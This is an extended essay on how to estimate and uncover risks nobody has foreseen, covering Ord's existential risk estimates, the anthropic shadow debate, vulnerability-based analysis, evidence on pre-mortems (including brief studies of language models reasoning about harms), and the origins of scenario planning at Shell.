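When a rocket explodes for a reason missing from its risk analysis, engineers find the reason and add it to the analysis. After human extinction, nobody would be left to do this. After other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation, survivors might understand the mistake but could not undo it.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that every proposed cause of extinction would also need an event that has been very improbable in the past or has never happened. Benjamin and colleagues could compare a rocket's total risk with its known risk because rockets had failed often enough to reveal the total. Nobody has observed the total risk of human extinction, so people who estimate it have to judge how much to add for the risks they have missed, and most add nothing.

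### Two rows called "other"

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who also co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave a personal estimate of the probability that each of eleven kinds of risk will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces these figures and argues for taking unlisted risks more seriously.

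| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change, nuclear war and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Supervolcanic eruptions and naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
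| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by people. Only the "unforeseen" row is a residual category. The "other" row combines scenarios that Ord names in the book. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, lists them as lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

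Ord therefore considers the risks that nobody has foreseen about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His estimate for these risks is rather low by the standards of engineering, although the commentary calls it surprisingly high next to his other figures. His estimates add up to about 19 percent, of which the unforeseen risks make up 3.3 points, so the total is only 1.2 times the known part. Benjamin and colleagues put that ratio at about 5 for the early space shuttle. Ord is in effect treating the list of threats to humanity as nearly as complete as the list for the Delta rocket, whose designers could learn from the wreckage of an earlier model.

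The figure is modest partly because Ord expects people to respond to the dangers. In an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put the total risk this century at one in six, but at one in three if humanity mostly carries on ignoring the dangers. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reports that Ord doesn't rate unknown risks higher mainly because most of them would come from future technologies, and by then people should be better at protecting themselves.

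Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the unforeseen risks could be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. The commentary doubts that anyone can be even that precise. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He judged the climate risk lower than before, the nuclear risk higher and the changes in the other two mixed, but gave no new numbers because "none of them have moved that far". The talk did not return to the unforeseen risks, and it is hard to see what evidence could have changed that estimate.

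Only one earlier source seems to have put a number on unknown risks. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put "unknown consequences" at 0.1 percent over a century. When Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed the published estimates in 2018, they found no other that covered unknown risks, according to *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 percent is about three times the sum of their figures for every named risk except AI. They gave AI a range from 0 to 10 percent, so unknown risks would make up three-quarters of the total at the bottom of that range and about one percent at the top.

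A forecasting survey can also ask for the total risk and leave the risk from unlisted causes implicit. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about extinction by 2100 from any cause and from several named causes, without a separate question about "other" causes. The superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 1 percent for the total, while their medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to just under 0.5 percent. For the experts, the median total was 6 percent and the sum was about 4.6 percent. These differences should not be read as probabilities of something unlisted, because medians do not add up the way one person's probabilities should, and none of the forecasters had to say what accounted for the difference.

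### What two thousand centuries of survival show

Ord's residual row covers only risks that people create. Undiscovered natural dangers may exist too, but the length of time humans have survived limits how large the total natural risk can be. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes in the interview that the natural risk is below roughly one in 2,000 per century. This is the hospital's reasoning from years without a flood, applied to a far longer record, and it covers undiscovered kinds of stellar explosion as well as asteroids. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) works out such limits in detail. It excludes nuclear weapons, climate change and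 other human-made risks, which most of our ancestors did not face.

Philosophers have discussed an objection to this argument for two decades. Anyone who looks back at human history will find that humanity survived, however dangerous that history was. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom coined the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could be around to observe. They argued that because these histories are missing from the record, a straightforward reading of the past will underestimate the rate of events that could have ended life.

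Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had used the same idea against one of the safety arguments for particle colliders. To avoid this problem, they compared the Earth's age with the ages of other habitable planets. If catastrophes often destroyed whole regions of space permanently, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so such catastrophes probably strike less than once in a billion years.

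Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. Thomas imagines a world where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption may end all life. Suppose half of eruptions are expected to be fatal, 100 generations have passed, and the rocks record five eruptions. Is the true chance of an eruption 5 percent per generation, as the record suggests, or 10 percent?

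Defenders of the anthropic shadow are right that worlds with many eruptions rarely have survivors, so survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would lead them to expect. Given that life has survived, five eruptions favour the 10 percent rate by about 2.5 to 1. But survival is also evidence about the rate. The probability that life survives 100 generations is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 8 percent, at the lower rate and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, at the higher rate, which favours the lower rate by about 13 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower rate by 5.3 to 1.

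Someone who tossed a biased coin 100 times and saw five heads would get exactly the same answer. If p is the chance of an eruption, the probability of a history with five eruptions and no deaths is proportional to

p⁵ (1 − p)⁹⁵ × 0.5⁵

The last factor is the chance that all five eruptions spared life. It is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when the analyst compares one rate with another.

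The dispute is about whether survivors can count their survival as evidence of safety, given that they could not have observed anything else. A familiar analogy suggests they cannot. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only big fish, whether or not the pond has small ones, so the catch is no evidence about small fish. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has such holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, a long history is more likely on a safe planet than on a dangerous one. A Martian watching from a distance could easily take Earth's long history as evidence that the planet is safe, and Thomas thinks people on Earth should do the same.

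A reader's reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, an online discussion of Thomas's paper, compares two hypotheses that start out equally likely, one with a one in two chance of extinction each year and the other with a one in ten chance. After only five years of survival, the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a related point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. The geological record already gives the planet's inhabitants any information they could get from the colour.

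Thomas's arithmetic is right, and the case for the anthropic shadow needs a further premise, that one's own existence is not ordinary evidence, which philosophers have not settled. If Thomas is right, analysts can bound the risk from undiscovered natural causes, one part of the residual category, quite well. The same argument does not bound the risk from engineered viruses or any other recent invention, because humanity has not survived 2,000 centuries with them.

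### The list that scientists would have made in 1930

To show how much may be missing from the human-made part, Ord asks which existential risks the scientific establishment of 1930 would have listed for the next hundred years. They would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would also have left out engineered pandemics, since scientists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s, and AI, which scientists did not discuss seriously until the 1950s. They would probably have left out asteroids too. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters, and proposed only in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs.

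*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* argues from this history. In Ord's table, natural risks have the lowest probabilities, risks that arrived in the twentieth century have higher ones, and risks from technologies that do not yet exist in their dangerous form have the highest. If the trend continues, nobody has thought of some of the worst risks yet.

The essay separates unknown risks that are possible today from those that would need a future technology. Nuclear winter was once an unknown risk of the first kind. The United States had the bomb in 1945, but scientists did not work out until 1982 and 1983 that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and chill the planet. Unknown risks that are already possible raise the probability of catastrophe now. A risk that depends on a technology invented in the 2070s does not affect an estimate for the coming decade, but it matters a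 great deal to an estimate for the century.

Torres (2015), in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, adds undiscovered natural phenomena, combinations of known disasters and unintended consequences. Torres's example of an unintended consequence is the car. In the 1890s, one forecast put horse manure nine feet deep in the streets of London by 1950, and people welcomed the car as an environmental saviour. Torres holds that nobody at the time could have known what its exhaust would do to the climate. That is a little too strong, because Ord traces the idea of human-caused warming to 1896. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) robots kill almost everyone. The scientists of 1930 would have missed some risks that were already known or imagined by people they would not have thought to ask.

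Torres also argues that humans may be unable to understand some dangers, much as a dog in Hiroshima could not have understood the atomic bomb, so people should raise their estimate of the probability of annihilation, whatever it is now. But humans could equally be missing reasons why the world is safer than it looks, and the argument doesn't show how large the increase should be.

The 1930 argument is weaker than the one from rocket accidents, because the causes that engineers had missed did destroy rockets, while none of the risks that scientists have added to the list since 1930 has destroyed humanity. The history shows that the old list was incomplete, but the claim that it left out most of the danger rests on estimates like Ord's. Those estimates may be too high, especially for the newest risks. Asteroids seem a plausible way for humanity to end until one learns how long it has gone without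 a fatal impact, and new technologies have no such record that would justify lowering their estimates. Some past fears have also proved unfounded. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculation showed that it could not. Finally, when people rank very uncertain estimates, the highest tend to have the largest upward errors, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

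*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* discusses the worry that estimates of extinction risk are inflated but does not accept it. It argues that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once, which is reason enough to think the present is more dangerous than most of history. This is a good answer for nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for unknown risks because, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has ever come close to one.

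Other objections are that the estimates do leave something out, but that it matters little. One is that Ord's categories are broad enough to cover most surprises already. A new way for AI to cause a catastrophe would fall under AI, just as a jammed impeller falls under "backup does not start". A more compelling objection, according to the essay, is that a superintelligent AI would change who controls the future, which few other inventions could do, and a friendly one might remove the remaining risks, known and unknown. Ord himself argues that people will probably be more careful by the time new risks appear. The essay's response is that they may become more careful only because somebody took unknown risks seriously beforehand.

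### Whether searching is worth the time

The most practical objection is that nobody can work on a danger without knowing what it is. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* partly accepts this, saying that more thought might uncover risks that are already possible but probably would not predict those that depend on future technology. A reader disagreed, noting that people described the dangers of AI and nanotechnology well before anyone could build the dangerous versions. But such warnings may come late: Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was overseeing the first reactor within about four years.

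A simple game shows how time might be divided between searching for new risks and reducing known ones. There are 100 possible extinction events, sorted into categories, and a bad roll of the dice in any turn makes one of them happen. A player who is still alive can spend one turn eliminating a known category of any size, or two turns uncovering a hidden one, which then takes another turn to eliminate. In an extreme case, each event has its own category, with 18 categories known and 82 hidden. The player needs 18 turns to eliminate the known categories and 82 × 3 = 246 to uncover and eliminate the hidden ones, for a total of 264. Uncovering takes 164 of these turns, or 62 percent.

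In this case, the player should clear the 18 known categories before searching for hidden ones. Eliminating a known category removes one event per turn, while finding and eliminating a hidden one removes one event every three turns. Searching first makes sense only if the hidden categories are on average about three times as large as the known ones.

The answer depends heavily on how long elimination takes. The game assumes that one turn is enough, but decades of effort have not eliminated the risk of nuclear war. If elimination took 50 turns and discovery still took two, a hidden category would take 52 turns to find and eliminate, compared with 50 for a known one. Searching first would then be worthwhile if hidden categories were even slightly larger than known ones. The game also assumes that every search succeeds and that the number of possible events never grows. Searching is worth less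 if it often fails, and new technologies may keep adding events, in which case the player never finishes.

### Starting from what would break

Instead of looking for more things that could attack humanity, an analyst can ask what humanity cannot do without. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take this approach from the study of natural disasters and write existential risk as

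risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". The third factor, exposure, is what brings the hazard into contact with the vulnerability. For the hospital, the hazard is groundwater, the vulnerability is the electrical panel that both the pumps and the alarm share, and the exposure comes from having a basement below the water table. Nobody multiplies actual numbers in this formula. It is a reminder to look for all three factors, while most lists of existential risks cover only hazards.

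Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need to eat almost every day. Others exist because nobody acted, such as the lack of alternative foods for a winter caused by volcanic ash. Others arise because people acted carelessly, such as the dependence of farmers around the world on the same few uniform crops. People maintain a few on purpose. For example, countries that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher risk of accidental war to deter an attack.

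*What could go wrong?*, a review of lists of catastrophes, summarises a related scheme that Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed in 2018. They classify a catastrophe first by the critical system it damages, from physical and biogeochemical systems through cells, organs and whole organisms to ecosystems and society's technology. They then ask how the damage spreads around the world. The event may itself be global in scale, the damage may spread through networks that people have built, or the cause may copy itself, as a virus does. Finally, they ask at what level prevention fails, from individuals to institutions and beyond. Many of the catastrophes they examined would disrupt the food supply.

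Tracing the food supply backwards is much like drawing a fault tree with "most people have nothing to eat" as the top event. Crops need sunlight, and volcanic ash, dust from an asteroid and soot from a nuclear war would all block it in much the same way. An analyst who has written down "too little sunlight for a year" has therefore also covered any source of darkness that nobody has thought of. Crops must also stay healthy, and an engineered disease could spread quickly through fields of near-identical plants. People then have to transport the harvest. A team of 32 scientists looking for neglected global risks submitted 96 and narrowed them to 15, including cascading failures in the food system and the loss of a few major trade hubs, neither of which would appear on a list like Ord's.

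The method can also be used to rule out causes. According to one estimate that Wiblin and colleagues mention, losing every pollinator would reduce crop production by only 3 to 8 percent.

Working backwards from the loss of a critical system finds causes that a list of hazards misses, mostly combinations and slow failures, but it is less clear that it finds new hazards. Avin and colleagues illustrated their scheme with eight scenarios, including an asteroid, a supervolcano, a nuclear war and a natural pandemic, all of which were already on other lists. The analyst must also know which systems are critical. Nobody could have worked backwards from the loss of the ozone layer before scientists understood it.

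It is also impractical to list every way people could die. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* attempts a list but abandons the attempt after about a dozen categories, such as molecules that disable the machinery of human cells, or a worldwide loss of the wish to have children. These categories are broad enough to include things nobody has imagined, but too vague for anyone to estimate their probability. Liu and colleagues concede that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes our whole region of space uninhabitable, would make every vulnerability irrelevant.

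A failure of the food supply might not cause extinction either. *What could go wrong?* reports that ÓhÉigeartaigh finds most catastrophes would leave some people alive, because places such as Australia would remain fairly habitable even after a supervolcano. ÓhÉigeartaigh worries more that power and food supplies could fail one after another and leave the survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster, whatever it might be.

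## Pre-mortems, which assume the plan has already failed

In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team that its plan has already failed and asks why, instead of asking what could go wrong. This tries to get round the problem that the people who know a plan best usually wrote it and want it to work. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise with colleagues. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) compares it with a medical post-mortem, which comes too late to help the patient.

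A pre-mortem produces a list of possible causes of failure, without probabilities. Its value to risk analysis depends on whether the list includes real causes that an ordinary discussion would have left out.

### The procedure

Suppose the hospital has planned but not yet installed its two pumps and alarm. The manager calls a meeting and first explains the plan, which also sets the scope of the exercise. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) is an association of companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* recommends that the briefing cover the first period of operation as well as construction, so that the team can still design out a weakness that would cripple the finished plant.

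Next, the manager announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a guide based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows a disaster but not its cause. The hospital's manager might say that it is next March and the basement is full of water. Klein's reason for this step is that even people who worry about a plan assume, without noticing, that it will work, which limits what they look for.

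Everyone then spends a few minutes silently writing down their own reasons for the failure. In ordinary brainstorming, according to EFCOG, the most vocal people set the direction and the others follow. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people normally wouldn't mention for fear of being impolitic. In one very large company's session, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest in it faded when the chief executive retired.

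People then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have no more. The project manager goes first, which presumably makes it easier for junior staff to criticise the plan. Taking turns also stops the first speaker from giving all the reasons that others had planned to give.

Finally, the manager uses the list to improve the plan. The National Weather Service guide suggests tackling the two or three greatest concerns immediately and arranging another meeting for the rest. The team should also reread the list every three or four months to stay alert to emerging problems.

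### Causes people forget and causes they keep quiet

A pre-mortem can lengthen a list of causes by leading people to think of new ones or to mention ones they already had in mind.

Klein's best example is of the second kind. A team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. One member had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, but said in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It then turned out that the developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

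Klein can produce this silence on demand. McDermott (2023) describes a class in 2022 at which Klein handed out the agenda, gave people time to read it and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, including McDermott, who had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

In another of Klein's examples, a research project team held a 90-minute kickoff meeting in which nobody mentioned time constraints. In the pre-mortem, a senior executive suggested that the project had failed because there was too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. The executive may have known this all along or may have thought of it only when asked to assume that the project had failed, and the list of reasons for failure would look the same either way.

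Staying quiet about a risk and failing to see it need different remedies. If people are only keeping quiet, a box for anonymous notes might work as well as a pre-mortem. *Managing Overconfidence*, an article by J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that managers may hold back real concerns and say whatever gets a budget approved. It also describes a separate problem, that managers "may truly not recognize potential hazards".

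Some evidence suggests that people can find missing causes even when they have no colleagues to offend. In a version of the fault-tree experiments, hospitality managers saw a diagram of a restaurant's possible problems with six of its twelve causes missing. They underestimated the missing part by 46 percentage points. When managers added two causes of their own, the error fell to 23 points. With four it fell to 12, and with six it disappeared. This seems to conflict with the finding that people who produce long lists can conclude that little is left to find. But it shows that people often know of more causes than come to mind when they look at a list, at least in a business they work in.

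### Where the 30 percent comes from

The only research Klein's article cites is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. This claim appears in many guides to the method, but it is wrong. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people came up with about 30 percent more reasons, and that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were. The difference matters because a team gains nothing from listing more causes if the extra ones are implausible.

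The figure's meaning has since changed further. The Alliance for Decision Education tells readers that people who imagine an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which would mean they are wrong 70% of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues studied what they called prospective hindsight, in which people explain a future event as though it had already happened. This moves the event into the past and also makes it certain. They varied these two changes separately, setting events in the past or the future and presenting them as certain or merely possible.

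The shift in time made little difference, but certainty had a large effect. People gave longer explanations for events presented as certain, with a higher share of specific incidents and actions. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people chose rather than how long they spent on it. In the hospital manager's announcement, saying that the basement has flooded therefore matters much more than saying that it is next March.

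A pre-mortem deliberately uses the hindsight that distorts accident investigations. A team that is certain a plan has failed will easily find reasons, whether or not the plan is flawed, so producing more reasons is useful only if some of them are right.

### Confidence in the plan

Collins calls the academic literature on pre-mortems thin, and much of it measures confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The pre-mortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

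Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the students' ratings cannot show whether they were. The recovery could also be a problem, because a team that has fixed everything on its list may feel that the plan is safe, even though the fixes do nothing about causes nobody listed.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a smaller experiment in which 53 students considered a university's plan for making people change their passwords after a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, others imagined that it had succeeded, and a third group did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure differed from the third group in how their confidence changed. Another 43 students did the pre-mortem either alone or in groups, with no detectable difference between the two. That suggests the loss of confidence does not depend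 on hearing other people's reasons, but an experiment this small could easily miss a difference.

Related research on individuals has had mixed results. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes a test in which a company's managers predicted whether its current liabilities would exceed a certain figure. Those who simply answered were right 54 percent of the time and on average 72 percent confident. Those who first had to give the main reason they might be wrong were right 62 percent of the time and 73 percent confident. Thinking of an objection improved their answers but left them overconfident. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure to replicate a 2004 finding that students overcame overconfidence about an exam by listing reasons they might do badly.

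### A test with an answer key

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) compared the lists of risks that teams produced by brainstorming and by pre-mortem. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in one of the two methods. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse.

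A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The plan came from a historical case in which the original planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks. The panel called these "black swans" and checked which of them appeared on each team's list.

Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks, made more effective changes to the plan and were better at finding the black swans. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the comparison, Gallop says the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

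This is the best evidence for the method, because the panel had a list of problems that had actually occurred and didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion of what might go wrong. The list was short, though, because it came from a single project. The experiment was also small, since its 101 participants formed only about twenty teams, or ten for each technique.

The black swans were risks that the original planners had missed, but other people could still have known about them. Teams identified them in 45 minutes without doing any tests or research, so somebody already had the necessary knowledge. Gallop and colleagues credit the pre-mortem with overcoming "deliberate ignorance" and bringing out different points of view, both of which concern knowledge that a team already has.

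### Thirty-nine pre-mortems at Savannah River

The largest set of field data comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. Staff there tried the method shortly after Klein's article appeared and documented 46 risks in about two hours. EFCOG's 2017 paper covers 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years, which identified 1,232 risks. Sessions took about three hours and identified 32 risks on average, with a range of 11 to 60.

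The facilitators followed Klein's instructions closely. They asked participants to imagine a failure so bad that it led to lawsuits and job losses, and that participants would avoid eye contact with a colleague in the street.

After a pre-mortem, project staff normally reviewed the project's activities, such as design, permits and testing, one at a time to look for further risks. Pre-mortems produced 313 (74 percent) of the 425 risks that ended up in project registers, and these later reviews produced the other 112. The mix of serious and minor risks was similar for both methods. EFCOG concludes that a pre-mortem identifies the "vast majority" of risks.

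The 74 percent is a share of the risks in the register, which leaves out any that both methods missed. If each project had ten more dangers that nobody noticed, the figure would still be 74 percent. The pre-mortem also went first, so it got credit for every risk that both methods would have found.

Two searches can give some idea of what both have missed, but only if the second search starts from a blank page. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many of the fish in a second catch were also in the first. The equivalent formula for risks is

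missed by both ≈ (found only by the pre-mortem × found only by the review) / found by both

If the reviewers had worked without seeing the pre-mortem's list and had found 280 of its 313 risks again, along with their 112 new ones, an estimated 33 × 112 / 280 = 13 risks would still be missing. If they had found only 112 of the 313 again, the estimate would be 201 × 112 / 112 = 201. The register would contain 425 risks in both cases. At Savannah River the reviewers looked for additions to an existing list, so we don't know how many of the listed risks they would have found on their own.

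Even starting from a blank page would not make the searches fully independent. If nobody at the site knows about a danger, both groups will miss it, and the formula's estimate will be too low.

A better check is to compare the list with what later goes wrong. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at a clinic for patients taking anticoagulants, between the hazards that each of two other techniques had predicted and risks identified in retrospect. EFCOG made no such comparison. Its data are good evidence that a pre-mortem finds many risks with little effort, but they can't show that it finds most of them.

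### From the list to the plan

A longer list helps only if somebody acts on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams through a year-long computer game project. Early in the year, each team did a pre-mortem, which produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, such as by having too many levels. Yet few teams revised their plans to simplify the game.

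The teams had turned a possible unknown risk into an underappreciated one. The same limit applies to *Challenger*. Thiokol's engineers raised the O-ring problem without a pre-mortem, but holding one with the officials who gave the final approval might at least have informed those officials of the objection.

People can also choose causes in a self-serving way. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise.

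Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. The groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction.

These participants worked alone on their own goals, so the result may not carry over to a team examining a shared plan. Outside causes can also be relevant to risk analysis. A burst water main in the street belongs on the hospital's list even though the hospital can't control it. The danger is that the team lists the water main but leaves out its own habit of switching off the alarm during maintenance.

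Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that when a government holds a pre-mortem, news of it may leak and undermine support for the strategy, and participants may use the exercise to weaken the plan. They have therefore held pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed American military concepts from 2002 to 2007, recalls that the pre-mortem taught them something new in each of a couple of dozen reviews. That is encouraging, but without a written record nobody can later compare what the group foresaw with what happened.

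### Pre-mortems for language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried similar instructions on language models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, describe their method as "premortem reasoning". Before answering a question, the model lists harms that might result, works out their consequences and sets itself constraints to avoid them. Unlike Klein's teams, the model does not start by assuming that a failure has already happened.

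Researchers tested models on 2,652 harmful requests involving finance, law and medicine, and had three other models rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 3.38 without special instructions, 2.64 with an ordinary safety instruction and 2.17 when it listed harms before answering. It averaged 3.50 when told only to reason step by step, so extra thinking alone did not help.

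In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote plans for 100 tasks. A prompt called "counterfactual foresight", which made the model go through a set of checks before planning, reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan, including 0.58 latent failures. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, or 0.18 per plan from an average of 0.55, although the uncertainty on that figure is wide.

These improvements show that models, like people, can fail to use knowledge they already have. They are not evidence that the models discovered new kinds of harm, because the researchers could score only failures that their tests could detect.

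*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) is closer to the experiments on human confidence. AI agents estimated whether a finished programming task had succeeded, and some were told to search for bugs and failure modes first. The search reduced the calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. It also roughly doubled the cost, to $0.52 a task.

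The agents improved less at telling good work from bad. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini from 0.51 to 0.57, while GPT stayed at about 0.55. GPT's overall level of doubt became more appropriate, but it got no better at spotting which tasks had failed. The same could be true of Veinott's students, whose lower confidence doesn't show that they found the plan's real weaknesses.

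A human team might also include a language model, whose training data covers electrical panels, groundwater chemistry and much else that the hospital's staff may not know. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models greatly increased the number of ideas but often reduced their diversity and originality. For example, when asked for the risks of AI, models often gave generic answers such as privacy and bias and missed harms specific to the system. Most of those studies date from 2023 to 2025, so current models may do better.

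### What the people in the room know

The evidence is fairly clear that a pre-mortem helps people recall and mention causes that somebody in the room knows, and it probably does this better than brainstorming. The hospital's team would be likely to find the shared electrical panel if an electrician attended. Without one, the team could imagine a flooded basement and still blame the pumps instead of the panel.

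Who takes part may therefore matter as much as the procedure. EFCOG recommends adding "wild card" members, experienced people from outside the project who tend to challenge the way things are done. These people can point out causes that the analysts don't know about. But whoever chooses them has to guess which kind of knowledge is missing, and would invite an electrician, for example, only after thinking of electrical problems.

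A pre-mortem may also reveal risks that depend on facts known to different people. The hospital's technician knows that the alarm is off during maintenance, and the analyst knows that the calculation treats the two outages as independent. Neither has reason to worry until one hears what the other has written down. Klein's procedure seems well suited to finding such risks, but none of the experiments measured this separately.

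There is no evidence that pre-mortems work for causes that nobody knows, and it is hard to see how they could. The hospital's staff could not discover an unknown reaction between its groundwater and its pump seals just by imagining a failure. They might still write "something in the water damaged the seals" and send a sample to a laboratory. Similarly, if someone had asked the designers of Castle Bravo to assume that the explosion had been far too large, they might have questioned their assumption about lithium-7, but they would still have needed an experiment to test it.

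## Scenario planning and detailed stories of catastrophe

Scenario planning starts with the world around a plan, whereas a pre-mortem starts with the plan's failure. Planners write several detailed accounts of how that world might change and ask how the plan would do in each. The hospital's planners might describe a decade of dry summers in which the water table drops, and another in which builders pave the fields uphill and every storm sends a surge of water towards the basement.

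A planning scenario is one of several futures used to test a plan. Unlike a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets, such as a row of the hospital's table, it may end well, may overlap with the others, and needs no probability. Four planning scenarios therefore don't make up a risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, and planners don't claim that the real future must match one of them.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

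Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made scenario planning known in the 1950s and 1960s by writing out, step by step, how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. Planners at the French branch of the oil company Shell knew of Kahn's approach and tried it on their own business. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the method developed at Shell, where Pierre Wack ran scenario planning for most of the 1970s.

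The French planners began with two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. Combining them gave four futures, which didn't help anyone make decisions. A set of four for the whole company fared no better with top management in the early 1970s. One of these was a "surprise-free" future close to what managers already expected. Wack thinks such a future rarely comes true but belongs in every set, because managers will reject a set in which everything looks unfamiliar.

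The planners made progress when they separated what was still uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. Wack compared the settled part to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which is bound to reach the towns downstream within days. To find out what was already settled about oil, the planners studied each producing country's interests. Saudi Arabia could not usefully spend the income from pumping as much oil as the world would want, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it had reason to seek higher prices. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was rising fast in America, Europe and Japan.

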